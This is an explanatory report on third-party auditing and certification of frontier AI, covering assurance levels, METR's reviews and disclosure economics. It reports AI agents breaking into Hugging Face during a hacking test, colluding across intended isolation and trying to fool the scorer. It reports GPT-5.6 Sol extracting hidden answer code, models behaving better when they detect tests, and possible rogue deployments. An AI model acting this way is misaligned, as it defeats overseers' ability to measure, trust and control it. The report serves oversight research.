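# Third-party assurance and certification of frontier AI, and how governments can start it

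## What assurance and certification mean, and why outsiders want them

In third-party assurance, an independent body checks a claim against evidence so that outsiders can have justified confidence in it. Accountants do this for company accounts, and laboratories do it for electrical goods. Such a check can lead to certification, a formal statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. Third-party assurance is new at the leading AI companies. They bring in some outside testers, but they mostly run their own safety tests, write up the results and decide whether the results are good enough.

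The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. Lawmakers and researchers draw the line in different places. Bills in the United States count the computing that went into training and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long proposal for outside audits, instead count any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, because capability tracks risk more closely than computing does. Under the first rule a model stays on the list as it ages, and under the second it drops off. (Several of the proposal's authors work for bodies that test or insure AI, among them METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have some stake in whether audits catch on.)

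Most of these developers have also written their own rules, called frontier AI frameworks, for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their models. A framework typically sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, which results should worry it, and which safeguards must be in place before it goes further. Under its framework, for example, a developer might withhold a model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon until the model's safeguards reach a stated level. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 813*. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer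 Protection Committee. The public can therefore read the frameworks but has no auditor's report on whether developers follow them.

### Five terms and an electric heater

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell an electric heater to American offices. A laboratory runs the heater for hours and measures how hot the casing gets. This is an evaluation, called a test in product safety, and it produces only data. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, separates testing from any statement that the product passes. For AI, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do.

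An audit is broader. The auditor visits the factory, reads the production records, asks how staff handle faulty parts, and compares all this with a set of requirements. In the international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the requirements come before the audit so that the auditor knows what information to look for. For a frontier developer, an audit is a structured check of its claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, ending in a signed report.

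If the evidence is good enough, an independent body certifies that the heater meets the standard and lets the manufacturer put a mark on it. The best-known American mark, UL's, goes on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a certificate conveys assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee.

The last two terms apply to the laboratory, not the heater. Accreditation is a formal finding that the laboratory is competent and impartial. A licence is permission from a government to do the work. Here it comes from OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, which recognises private laboratories and lists the test standards each one may certify against. An old OSHA article named 37 types of product, including electric heaters, that needed approval from a recognised laboratory before anyone used them at work. Without OSHA's recognition, even an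 accredited laboratory's mark would not satisfy this rule.

The manufacturer could instead vouch for its own heater. Standards bodies call this a supplier's declaration, and it is a first-party statement because it comes from the maker. A check by the buyer is second-party. A third party neither makes the product nor has a user's interest in it. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, even an outside consultant is doing first-party work if it acts on the maker's behalf and under its control. Some of the outside testing that AI companies commission may well be first-party work in this sense.

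Self-declaration is acceptable for many goods. Carnahan and Phelps say it generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, penalties are effective, or bad products can be taken off the market. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, closely resemble a supplier's declaration, but frontier AI fits those conditions poorly. A heater company can recall a bad batch, but an AI developer that shuts down its own service still cannot recall a stolen copy of a model or undo an attack that the model helped someone carry out.

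### Who passes what to whom

The same roles carry over to AI. In outline, the exchanges run like this:

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Auditor | Access to models, records and staff, and usually the fee |
| Auditor | Developer | A full report, including problems to fix |
| Auditor | Users, insurers, investors, the public | A conclusion, often with a redacted report |
| Accreditation body | Auditor | A finding of competence and impartiality |
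| Government | Auditor | A licence, minimum rules, and penalties for negligent work |
| Those who rely on the result | Developer | Custom, insurance cover and capital, or a refusal |

Assurance exists for the people in the last row, who usually have no contract with the auditor. A hospital choosing a model wants to avoid running its own safety investigation, which it could not do well. An insurer wants to know which developers are riskier to insure. Investors want to know what liabilities they are taking on. Members of the public can be harmed if a model goes wrong, even if they never use it.

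Accreditation raises the question of who checks the accreditation bodies. The checking has to stop at some level, and Carnahan and Phelps note that these bodies declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them, which is a first-party statement at the top of the structure. Peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies examine one another, partly makes up for this weakness.

Governments could do the auditing themselves, and public institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues want private organizations to do most of the work under public supervision. They doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to keep up with the technology, and they would rather not have one institution write the rules, enforce them and carry out the inspections. Their proposal depends on effective supervision, because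 they expect audits to become an empty formality if nobody punishes negligent auditors.

### What a certificate covers

A certifier can examine four things in AI. The first is the model, which is the trained network. The second is a system built on the model, which adds software, instructions, filters and often tools such as a web browser. The third is the company's processes for assessing risk, protecting its secrets and deciding on a release. The fourth is a person, such as an auditor who has shown the right skills.

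Checking one of these does not replace checking the others. A model may be harmless when tested alone but dangerous once a developer connects it to tools and lets it act for hours. A system with good filters may pass a test while the company's own staff use a version without them. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a check on one part as a check on the whole. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose certificate is based on a standard for the electrical cord, though the heating element can start a fire even if the cord is flawless.

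Process certificates cause the most confusion, probably because they look so much like product certificates. A factory certified for quality management can still consistently make mediocre heaters. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by an international group of specialists, reports that people often mistake one kind of certificate for the other. It warns that a certificate for a company's AI management may not satisfy laws that require certification of a particular system. The group wants joint certificates that cover both the company's management and the system. That seems sensible for AI, because product tests leave so much unknown that how the developer works is also part of the evidence.

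Certifying people is narrower still, since a qualified auditor can do a poor audit. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered certifying individual practitioners, certifying the methods they use and accrediting their firms. All three apply to the people doing the checking, and the roadmap left certification of AI products out of its scope. A British buyer therefore learns nothing about an AI system just from knowing that an auditor is certified.

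Carnahan and Phelps observe that certification programmes usually serve mass-produced goods, where every heater, for example, is the same as the one tested in the laboratory. That assumption is harder to make about AI, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and a model can give different answers to the same question.

### Why careful and careless sellers look alike

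The economic case for third parties goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), an article about markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. The "lemons" are bad used cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining the Nobel prize Akerlof shared that year, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

For example, a year's use of a carefully built AI model might be worth $100 to a buyer and cost the developer $80 to provide, while a carelessly built one is worth $50 and costs $40. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell. If they can't, and half the models on offer are careful ones, a buyer can expect an average value of (0.5 × $100) + (0.5 × $50) = $75 and will pay no more than that. Careful developers need at least $80, so they leave the market or cut their safety work. Once buyers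 realise that only careless models are left, they offer at most $50. Each lost sale of a careful model would have made the buyer and developer $20 better off in total.

Careful developers can survive, and the market can avoid the collapse, if they make up more than 60% of it, because at that share the blind price reaches their $80 cost. At 70%, the price is $85, so a careful developer earns $5 on a sale and a careless one earns $45. This difference gives developers a constant incentive to cut corners secretly.

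If a trustworthy audit costs $10 per sale, the careful developer spends $90 in all, can show buyers the result and can charge up to $100. The careless developer has no reason to pay for an audit it would fail, so buyers can treat a missing certificate as a sign of carelessness. But an audit costing $25 per sale would raise the careful developer's total to $105, more than buyers would pay. And if careless developers can fool the auditor or pay for a pass, buyers again can't tell which developers are careful.

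Brundage and colleagues expect this pattern in frontier AI, where a less cautious company can make much the same safety claims as a responsible one at lower expense. This is a prediction from theory, not a measurement of the AI market. Buyers do learn something from experience and reputation, at least about frequent failures, but they learn less about rare disasters. They also have less reason to pay for preventing them. A firm that wants a customer-service chatbot gains very little from the developer's precautions against biological weapons, which mostly protect other people. Even a perfectly informed buyer might not pay for those precautions, so someone else, perhaps a government or an insurer, has to want the audit too.

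### Why publishing more is not enough

Making developers publish everything would be cheaper than using auditors. In theory, disclosure can work very well, even without a law requiring it. Suppose three developers have models worth $100, $75 and $50, and each can prove its model's quality at no cost. The developer of the $100 model publishes. Buyers then value the other two models at their average, $62.50, so the developer of the $75 model does better by publishing too. Buyers can then infer that the remaining model is the worst.

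Buyers can draw conclusions from a seller's silence only if they can verify and understand what sellers disclose, and if sellers lose nothing by disclosing it. Frontier AI meets neither condition. Developers rightly withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make a weapon, and of the defences that protect a model from theft. Because even careful developers have good reasons to keep quiet, buyers can't learn anything from their silence.

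Interpreting what developers do publish takes expertise. "The model failed the hacking test" could mean that it cannot hack, or that the testers gave it poor tools and little time. Brundage and colleagues complain that public material rarely gives the exact test conditions, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or left out bad results. Outsiders can try the public product themselves, but that will not reveal a more dangerous version used only inside the company, or a model that deliberately does badly on tests.

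A state-commissioned expert report on frontier AI policy in California also concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient." It cited the tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding of the evidence. The quotation appears in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a campaign paper arguing that without outside verification the California law may catch only flagrant cases.

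An auditor bound to secrecy can read what the public cannot and report a conclusion. This solves the confidentiality problem, but the auditor still needs the expertise to assess what it reads. Independence does not help if nobody knows how to measure a danger. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology grants that outsiders bring fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of skills, but still calls effective assessment an open technical challenge because tests often fail to measure what their designers intended. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework depend on methods that do not yet exist.

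### Where things stand in late 2026

Outside assessment of frontier models is now common, and private contracts govern most of it. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. The few who had deeper access worked under confidential, one-off agreements, and developers had a large say in the timing, the scope and what anyone could publish. Legislators have since passed the first measures on independent checks, including a California bill under which the state sets qualifications for private verification bodies, as ISE Magazine reported in *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

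## How an audit of a frontier AI developer is carried out

When Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026, nobody had done what they would call a full audit of a frontier developer. Their procedure is therefore a plan, though evaluators have tried many of its steps at real companies. Alongside the paper, Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, or AVERI (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described it as a research institute that would run some pilots to get auditing started but would not try to conduct audits at scale.

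### Agreeing the scope

An audit starts with a contract in which the developer and the auditor agree which risks, models and parts of the company the auditor will examine. A narrow scope can let a company technically keep its commitments while serious risks go unexamined, so Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to be free to widen the scope if they find something worrying during the audit.

The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk. Misuse is when someone deliberately uses a model for harm, such as a cyberattack, fraud or a biological weapon. Unintended behaviour ranges from an agent that permanently deletes a user's files to a model that resists human control. Information security covers theft of the model or customers' data, and sabotage of the model. Emergent social harms include emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm.

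To test this list, they compared it with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The list covered every entry except those that involved no frontier system, such as self-driving car cases, and those where the harm was slight. That is some reassurance, but a catalogue of past incidents can't include kinds of disaster that haven't happened yet. They left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI, because they wanted risks directly linked to something a company did or failed to do. By their reading, the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not cover emergent social harms, so an audit confined to those laws would skip these harms.

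### Why the whole company

Deciding how much of the company to include in an audit is harder. Most current assessments examine a model, sometimes with its surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to reach a conclusion about the entire company, so that they avoid the "abstraction error" of mistaking a part for the whole.

A developer has many models at any time, including research versions, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Any of these may be riskier than the flagship. A company might also guard its stored model badly even if it protects its public service well, and a thief who copies the model can run it without the public safeguards. At least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

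The auditor would look at the models and their software, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for a large share of its computing may have trained a model that it hasn't told the auditor about, or may not know what its own teams are doing.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, carried out a version of such an audit for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Tests of the public products could not have settled that question. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue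 deployment, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

The more systems an auditor covers in a fixed time, the less closely they can examine each one. Three weeks is enough to study one system reasonably well or twenty superficially. Brundage and colleagues accept that short audits will mostly be about one system, and they want this made clear in the audit report through the AI Assurance Levels, a scale of confidence.

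### From a claim to evidence

Suppose a developer states that its new model, with safeguards on, cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. This is too vague to check in one go, so the auditor breaks it into smaller claims that evidence could disprove:

- The company ran the tests it describes.
- Those tests measure the abilities that a novice would actually lack.
- The safeguards hold up against someone who tries hard to get round them.
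- The version on sale has the same safeguards as the version in the tests.
- The people who approved the release saw the results first.

The auditor then chooses criteria, which state what evidence would be good enough for each claim. For the safeguards, a criterion might be that a skilled team fails to break them in 100 hours. Setting the number before testing starts prevents either side from changing it after seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to choose the measures because a company could choose tests it will pass. They also acknowledge that no set of criteria is yet both generally accepted and detailed enough.

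The developer then gives the auditors access. It may have them work at its offices or on laptops that it monitors, as companies do when they show confidential files to a possible buyer. For the biological claim, the auditors need a version of the model without safeguards as well as the public one. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model refused because it lacks the knowledge or because a filter blocked the answer, in which case it could give the answer if the filter later fails.

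The developer should not see the auditor's test questions, because it could train the model on them. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it had tried a way to keep the questions hidden, working with AVERI and others on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its lighter models. After both sides had approved the code, AVERI sent encrypted questions into a sealed computing environment that held the model. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own questions on the same software, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* recounts. These trials show that hidden tests can work on a commercial model. But AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report, so the public learned nothing about how safe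 the model is.

### Testing, reading and asking

In a report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives three purposes for outside assessment. The first is to confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its conclusion follows from its results. A reviewer might find, for instance, that a quiz about dangerous microbes measures general knowledge of microbiology and is weak evidence of the ability to build a weapon. The second is to test how robust the developer's conclusion is by using different methods, including attacks on the safeguards. The third is to provide skills or staff that the developer's team lacks.

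Supplementation can make a model safer, but it gives outsiders little assurance, because a biologist who designs a test under the developer's direction is doing first-party work.

The Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal safety work and cannot replace it, because a company's own teams know its systems best. Brundage and colleagues agree, but they differ from the Forum on who should control the assessment. The Forum describes developers bringing in assessors when, and in as much depth as, the developers think most useful. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts and auditors who choose their own methods. The Forum's members are the companies that auditors would examine, which helps explain its preference, but the Forum is right that few organisations can yet do this work well.

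The auditor also reads release checklists, incident reports and records of decisions, because tests can't show whether the right people saw the results before a release. METR has done some of this at Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would misbehave in ways that helped cause a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also found weak reasoning in several places, and suspected that the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it noticed it was being tested. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of this kind among the first real audits of frontier AI, at the lowest of their assurance levels.

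The auditor would interview people in safety, security, policy and product to learn what the documents leave out, and compare their accounts with the written rules. For example, a policy may give the safety team a veto over releases, while the team's members say that nobody has ever dared to use it.

### Corrections, the report and follow-up

The developer reads a draft before publication and can correct factual errors, add evidence the auditor missed and respond to the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record these responses so that readers can see the company's objections, and they want arbitration for disputes the two sides can't settle.

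A company can easily gain too much influence at this step, even without asking for anything improper. METR sent the four companies a draft of its risk report a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. Yet METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement. In some cases it had dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. An editor might have cut such claims anyway, but it is uncomfortable that the assessor's relationship with the company influenced the decision.

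The final report gives the scope, level of confidence, conclusions and reasoning, and lists anything the auditor asked for but did not get. The board and executives receive the full text, as would regulators in some cases, and outsiders get a redacted version. Current practice is less consistent, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers' safety reports sometimes don't even name the outside evaluators.

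METR usefully states at the top of a report whether the company redacted anything important to the conclusions. Readers can't check this statement, but METR's reputation suffers if it turns out to be false. The statement doesn't cover companies that withdraw. METR let any company in its risk report withdraw silently before the company approved the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left.

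Follow-up means checking that the company fixed the problems the auditor found, and reassessing when a new model or a serious incident makes the old findings doubtful. In late 2025, nearly all assessments were one-off. METR designed its risk exercise to be repeated, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round for August to October 2026.

### A check on GPT-5.6 Sol

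METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in what appears to have been a fairly typical pre-release engagement, and published the assessment on June 26. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version without safeguards. It also shared the model's raw written reasoning and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR does not say how long the work took.

METR wanted to measure the model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The result then depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

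| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the top danger level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well have been right, but it relied partly on numbers from the company being assessed, and auditors should avoid that where they can.

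OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the publication. METR understood that they were checking for trade secrets, and reported that their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. Years earlier, it had similarly stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything.

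### The inquiry after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. The investigators looked into this one incident to answer seven agreed questions, and had no standard for OpenAI to pass or fail.

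They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and examined over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could not search the company's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the investigators and gave them about 285 records, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually shared a much fuller set. To test whether that set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Financial auditors similarly trace a sample of deliveries back to the accounts to see whether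 anything is missing. The extra data led METR to revise its report substantially, so a two-day inquiry would have given a poorer account.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An audit of only OpenAI's public products would have missed that model, which is a strong reason to audit the whole company.

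OpenAI kept considerable control over the investigation. It set the dates under review, and the agreed terms excluded the questions of whether its safeguards were effective and whether it had responded well. It could redact private information, and it limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than a hundred in the private one. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. It stood by its conclusions, but admitted it had been aware that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

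A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, blamed OpenAI, not METR, for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies refuse. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has made the milder request that companies log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

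### Can auditors keep up?

Models may change faster than auditors can work out how to test them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a set of tasks that METR had used to compare models no longer gave a usable result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards, but the institute could not properly test the final version, as Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

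Brundage and colleagues argue that parts of a company change at different speeds, so an auditor could check them at different intervals. It could examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major training run or release as it happens, and use software to monitor the product's settings continuously. This works well for governance, because a company doesn't rewrite its rules about who can stop a release every time it trains a model. It works less well for the models themselves, because much of the monitoring software still needs to be built and nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit.

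They also want to standardise the steps of an audit and leave the choice of methods to auditors, so that auditors can drop a test when it stops working. But if two auditors use different tests, a buyer can't easily tell which developer did better.

Auditors can also use AI to work faster. The Hugging Face investigators used AI agents to read records that were often millions of words long, and METR thought the job could not have been done in six days without them. But the investigators' agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the investigators' agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

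The GPT-5.5 case looks easier to fix. A rule could require developers to hold a release until the evaluator has tested the final version, and this needs no new science. It would delay the release by some days, which a company competing to release first may not accept voluntarily.

GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which gave METR some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR worried most about how to interpret a later model that misbehaves less, since the developer may have fixed the problem or training may have taught the model to hide it. Better tests and a few more days would not solve this. METR argued that nobody can tell which happened from testing before release, and that an outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

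## Levels of assurance and the access each one needs

Two auditors can both report that they found no serious problems, although one spent three weeks sending questions to a model and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers can tell such reports apart. At each of the four levels the auditor checks more directly and takes less on the company's word. (Computer security has a comparable ladder in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products.)

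The levels describe how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether the conclusion is good or bad for the company. In principle, an auditor could report with very high assurance that the company's safeguards are terrible.

### From AAL-1 to AAL-4

The earlier claim about novices and biological weapons can show how the levels differ.

In an AAL-1 audit, which gives "limited" assurance, a small team spends a few weeks or months on one system. The team sends questions to several versions of the model, reads the model's written reasoning, and can switch off the filters that block certain requests and answers. It also gets an organisation chart, some interviews about who reports to whom, and formal statements about how the company trained the model, most of which it has to accept without checking. The team could find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, or a basic failure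 in the safeguards. It could miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out, and it would have little chance of catching a company that was hiding something.

Its conclusion might be that three weeks of testing found no sign that the model helps novices with biological weapons. This is very little evidence about the company's other models, and it goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

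Some real reviews have relied on even less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for METR, used only Anthropic's own internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

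An AAL-2 audit gives "moderate" assurance and takes months at least. The auditor now relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It can remove every safeguard from the model, and it sees some internal information, such as samples of the training and testing logs and records of how the company used its computing power. It reads the company's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) and reruns a sample of the company's tests. It also interviews staff in several departments and compares statistical signatures to confirm that the model under audit is the one the public is using.

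The AAL-2 auditor could report that it repeated the company's biological tests and got the same results, and that staff followed the approval rules before release. It could expose carelessness, a policy that everyone ignores, or a company that shows outsiders only its best results. But the auditor assumes that its samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving it. If one team was running a version without safeguards, the audit could easily miss it.

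At AAL-3 ("high" assurance), the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. It can study the inner workings of every model and read internal messages about safety. Software continuously monitors for new training runs and changes to models, while the auditor reviews major decisions as the company makes them. Several accredited firms share the work, someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. The auditor could then say that it had missed no large training run, so the company is very unlikely to have a secret, more dangerous model. This conclusion still depends on the monitoring software working and on at least one of the auditors being honest and competent. Someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

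Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4, or "very high" assurance, may eventually be necessary for checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. They looked to arms control for ideas. At this level, independently chosen teams would inspect buildings at short notice, technicians would take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing. Governments would probably have to take part. Even then, a completely new method of evasion might succeed, or an attacker might exploit an unknown weakness in the cryptography that protects the records.

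### Which level to ask for now

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. For example, they suggest "most advanced" could mean any company that in the past year has produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They leave open which companies should eventually face the higher levels.

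They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. The leading developers could afford any of these, so money is probably not what rules out the higher levels.

The bigger problem is that much of the necessary technology and organisation does not exist yet. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor needs computing records that the company cannot falsify. Such records are technically hard to produce, and at the lower levels auditors will mostly have to rely on the company's own account of how it used its computing. AAL-3 also needs monitoring software that works across a whole company, enough accredited firms to staff an engagement for years, and a new way of paying them. AAL-4 needs all of this plus hardware that can prove what it has run. In January 2026 Brundage and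 colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

They expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of 2026, and they were nearly right about access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. This looks like much of the access that AAL-2 requires, though without accredited auditors or agreed methods.

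Anthropic chose to grant this access and could presumably have refused. A month earlier, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had bypassed the British testers for the first time. Legislators can make access depend less on goodwill, and the FRONTIER Act in the United States has clauses on access.

### How accountants grade their confidence

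Accountants already give two grades of assurance. In a review, which gives limited assurance, they mostly ask questions and look for figures that don't fit. They report that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. In a full audit, which gives reasonable assurance, they gather their own evidence, for example by counting stock and asking banks to confirm balances, and state that in their opinion the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance, a concept also used in aviation and nuclear power, means high confidence but not certainty.

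AAL-1 is named after limited assurance, and in both the auditor typically reports only that it found nothing wrong. None of the four levels is named after reasonable assurance, which is what accountants provide in a full audit. AAL-2 resembles a full audit in that the auditor gathers its own evidence and can make positive statements. But accountants doing a full audit must plan for the possibility that fraud has distorted the accounts, while an AAL-2 auditor assumes the company is not deliberately deceiving it. In that respect, reasonable assurance is closer to AAL-3. People who hear that an AI company has "passed an audit" and think of audited accounts will therefore probably expect too much of any AI audit available today.

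### What a pass is worth

The following calculation, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how far a pass should change someone's mind, which words like "moderate" and "high" leave unclear.

Suppose that auditors examine 1,000 models, and 200 of them have a serious flaw. The chance of a flaw before the audit, p, is therefore 0.2. The auditors catch a flaw with probability d, the detection rate. They also wrongly fail 5% of the sound models, so the false-alarm rate, f, is 0.05, and 760 of the 800 sound models pass. If d is 0.5, then 100 flawed models pass as well. That makes 860 passes, of which 100, or about 12%, are wrong. In general:

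chance of a flaw after a pass = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Detection rate | Flawed models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190 | 760 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 760 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 760 | 3% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 760 | 0.3% |

With a detection rate of 0.05, the auditors fail flawed models no more often than sound ones, so the chance of a flaw after a pass stays at 20%. With a rate of 0.9, that chance falls to about 3%. This might satisfy a company buying a model to answer customers' emails, but it would be alarming if the flaw could help someone start an epidemic. This is the basic reason for demanding higher levels of assurance where the possible harm is greater.

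The chance that a model has a serious flaw after passing an audit also depends on how common such flaws are. If half of all models had one, a model passed by an auditor with a detection rate of 0.5 would still have a 34% chance of having one.

Telling an auditor to fail anything doubtful may not fix a weak audit. Suppose an auditor already catches 90% of flaws, and being stricter raises its false alarm rate from 5% to 30% without catching more flaws. The chance that a model that passes has a flaw stays at about 3%, but the share of failed models that are actually sound rises from 18% to 57%. Developers would soon have good reason to ignore the auditor.

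A second audit can help more. If each auditor catches half of all flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, a second audit that finds nothing would lower the chance of a flaw from 12% to about 6%. If whatever fooled the first auditor also fools the second, the chance stays at about 12%.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it does in ordinary use. The detection rate would then fall, and because every auditor would test the same model, a second audit might not help much.

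Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model, as it worked. Removing the model's thoughts about tests raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anyone who had seen only the model's normal test results would have underestimated the misbehaviour by nearly half.

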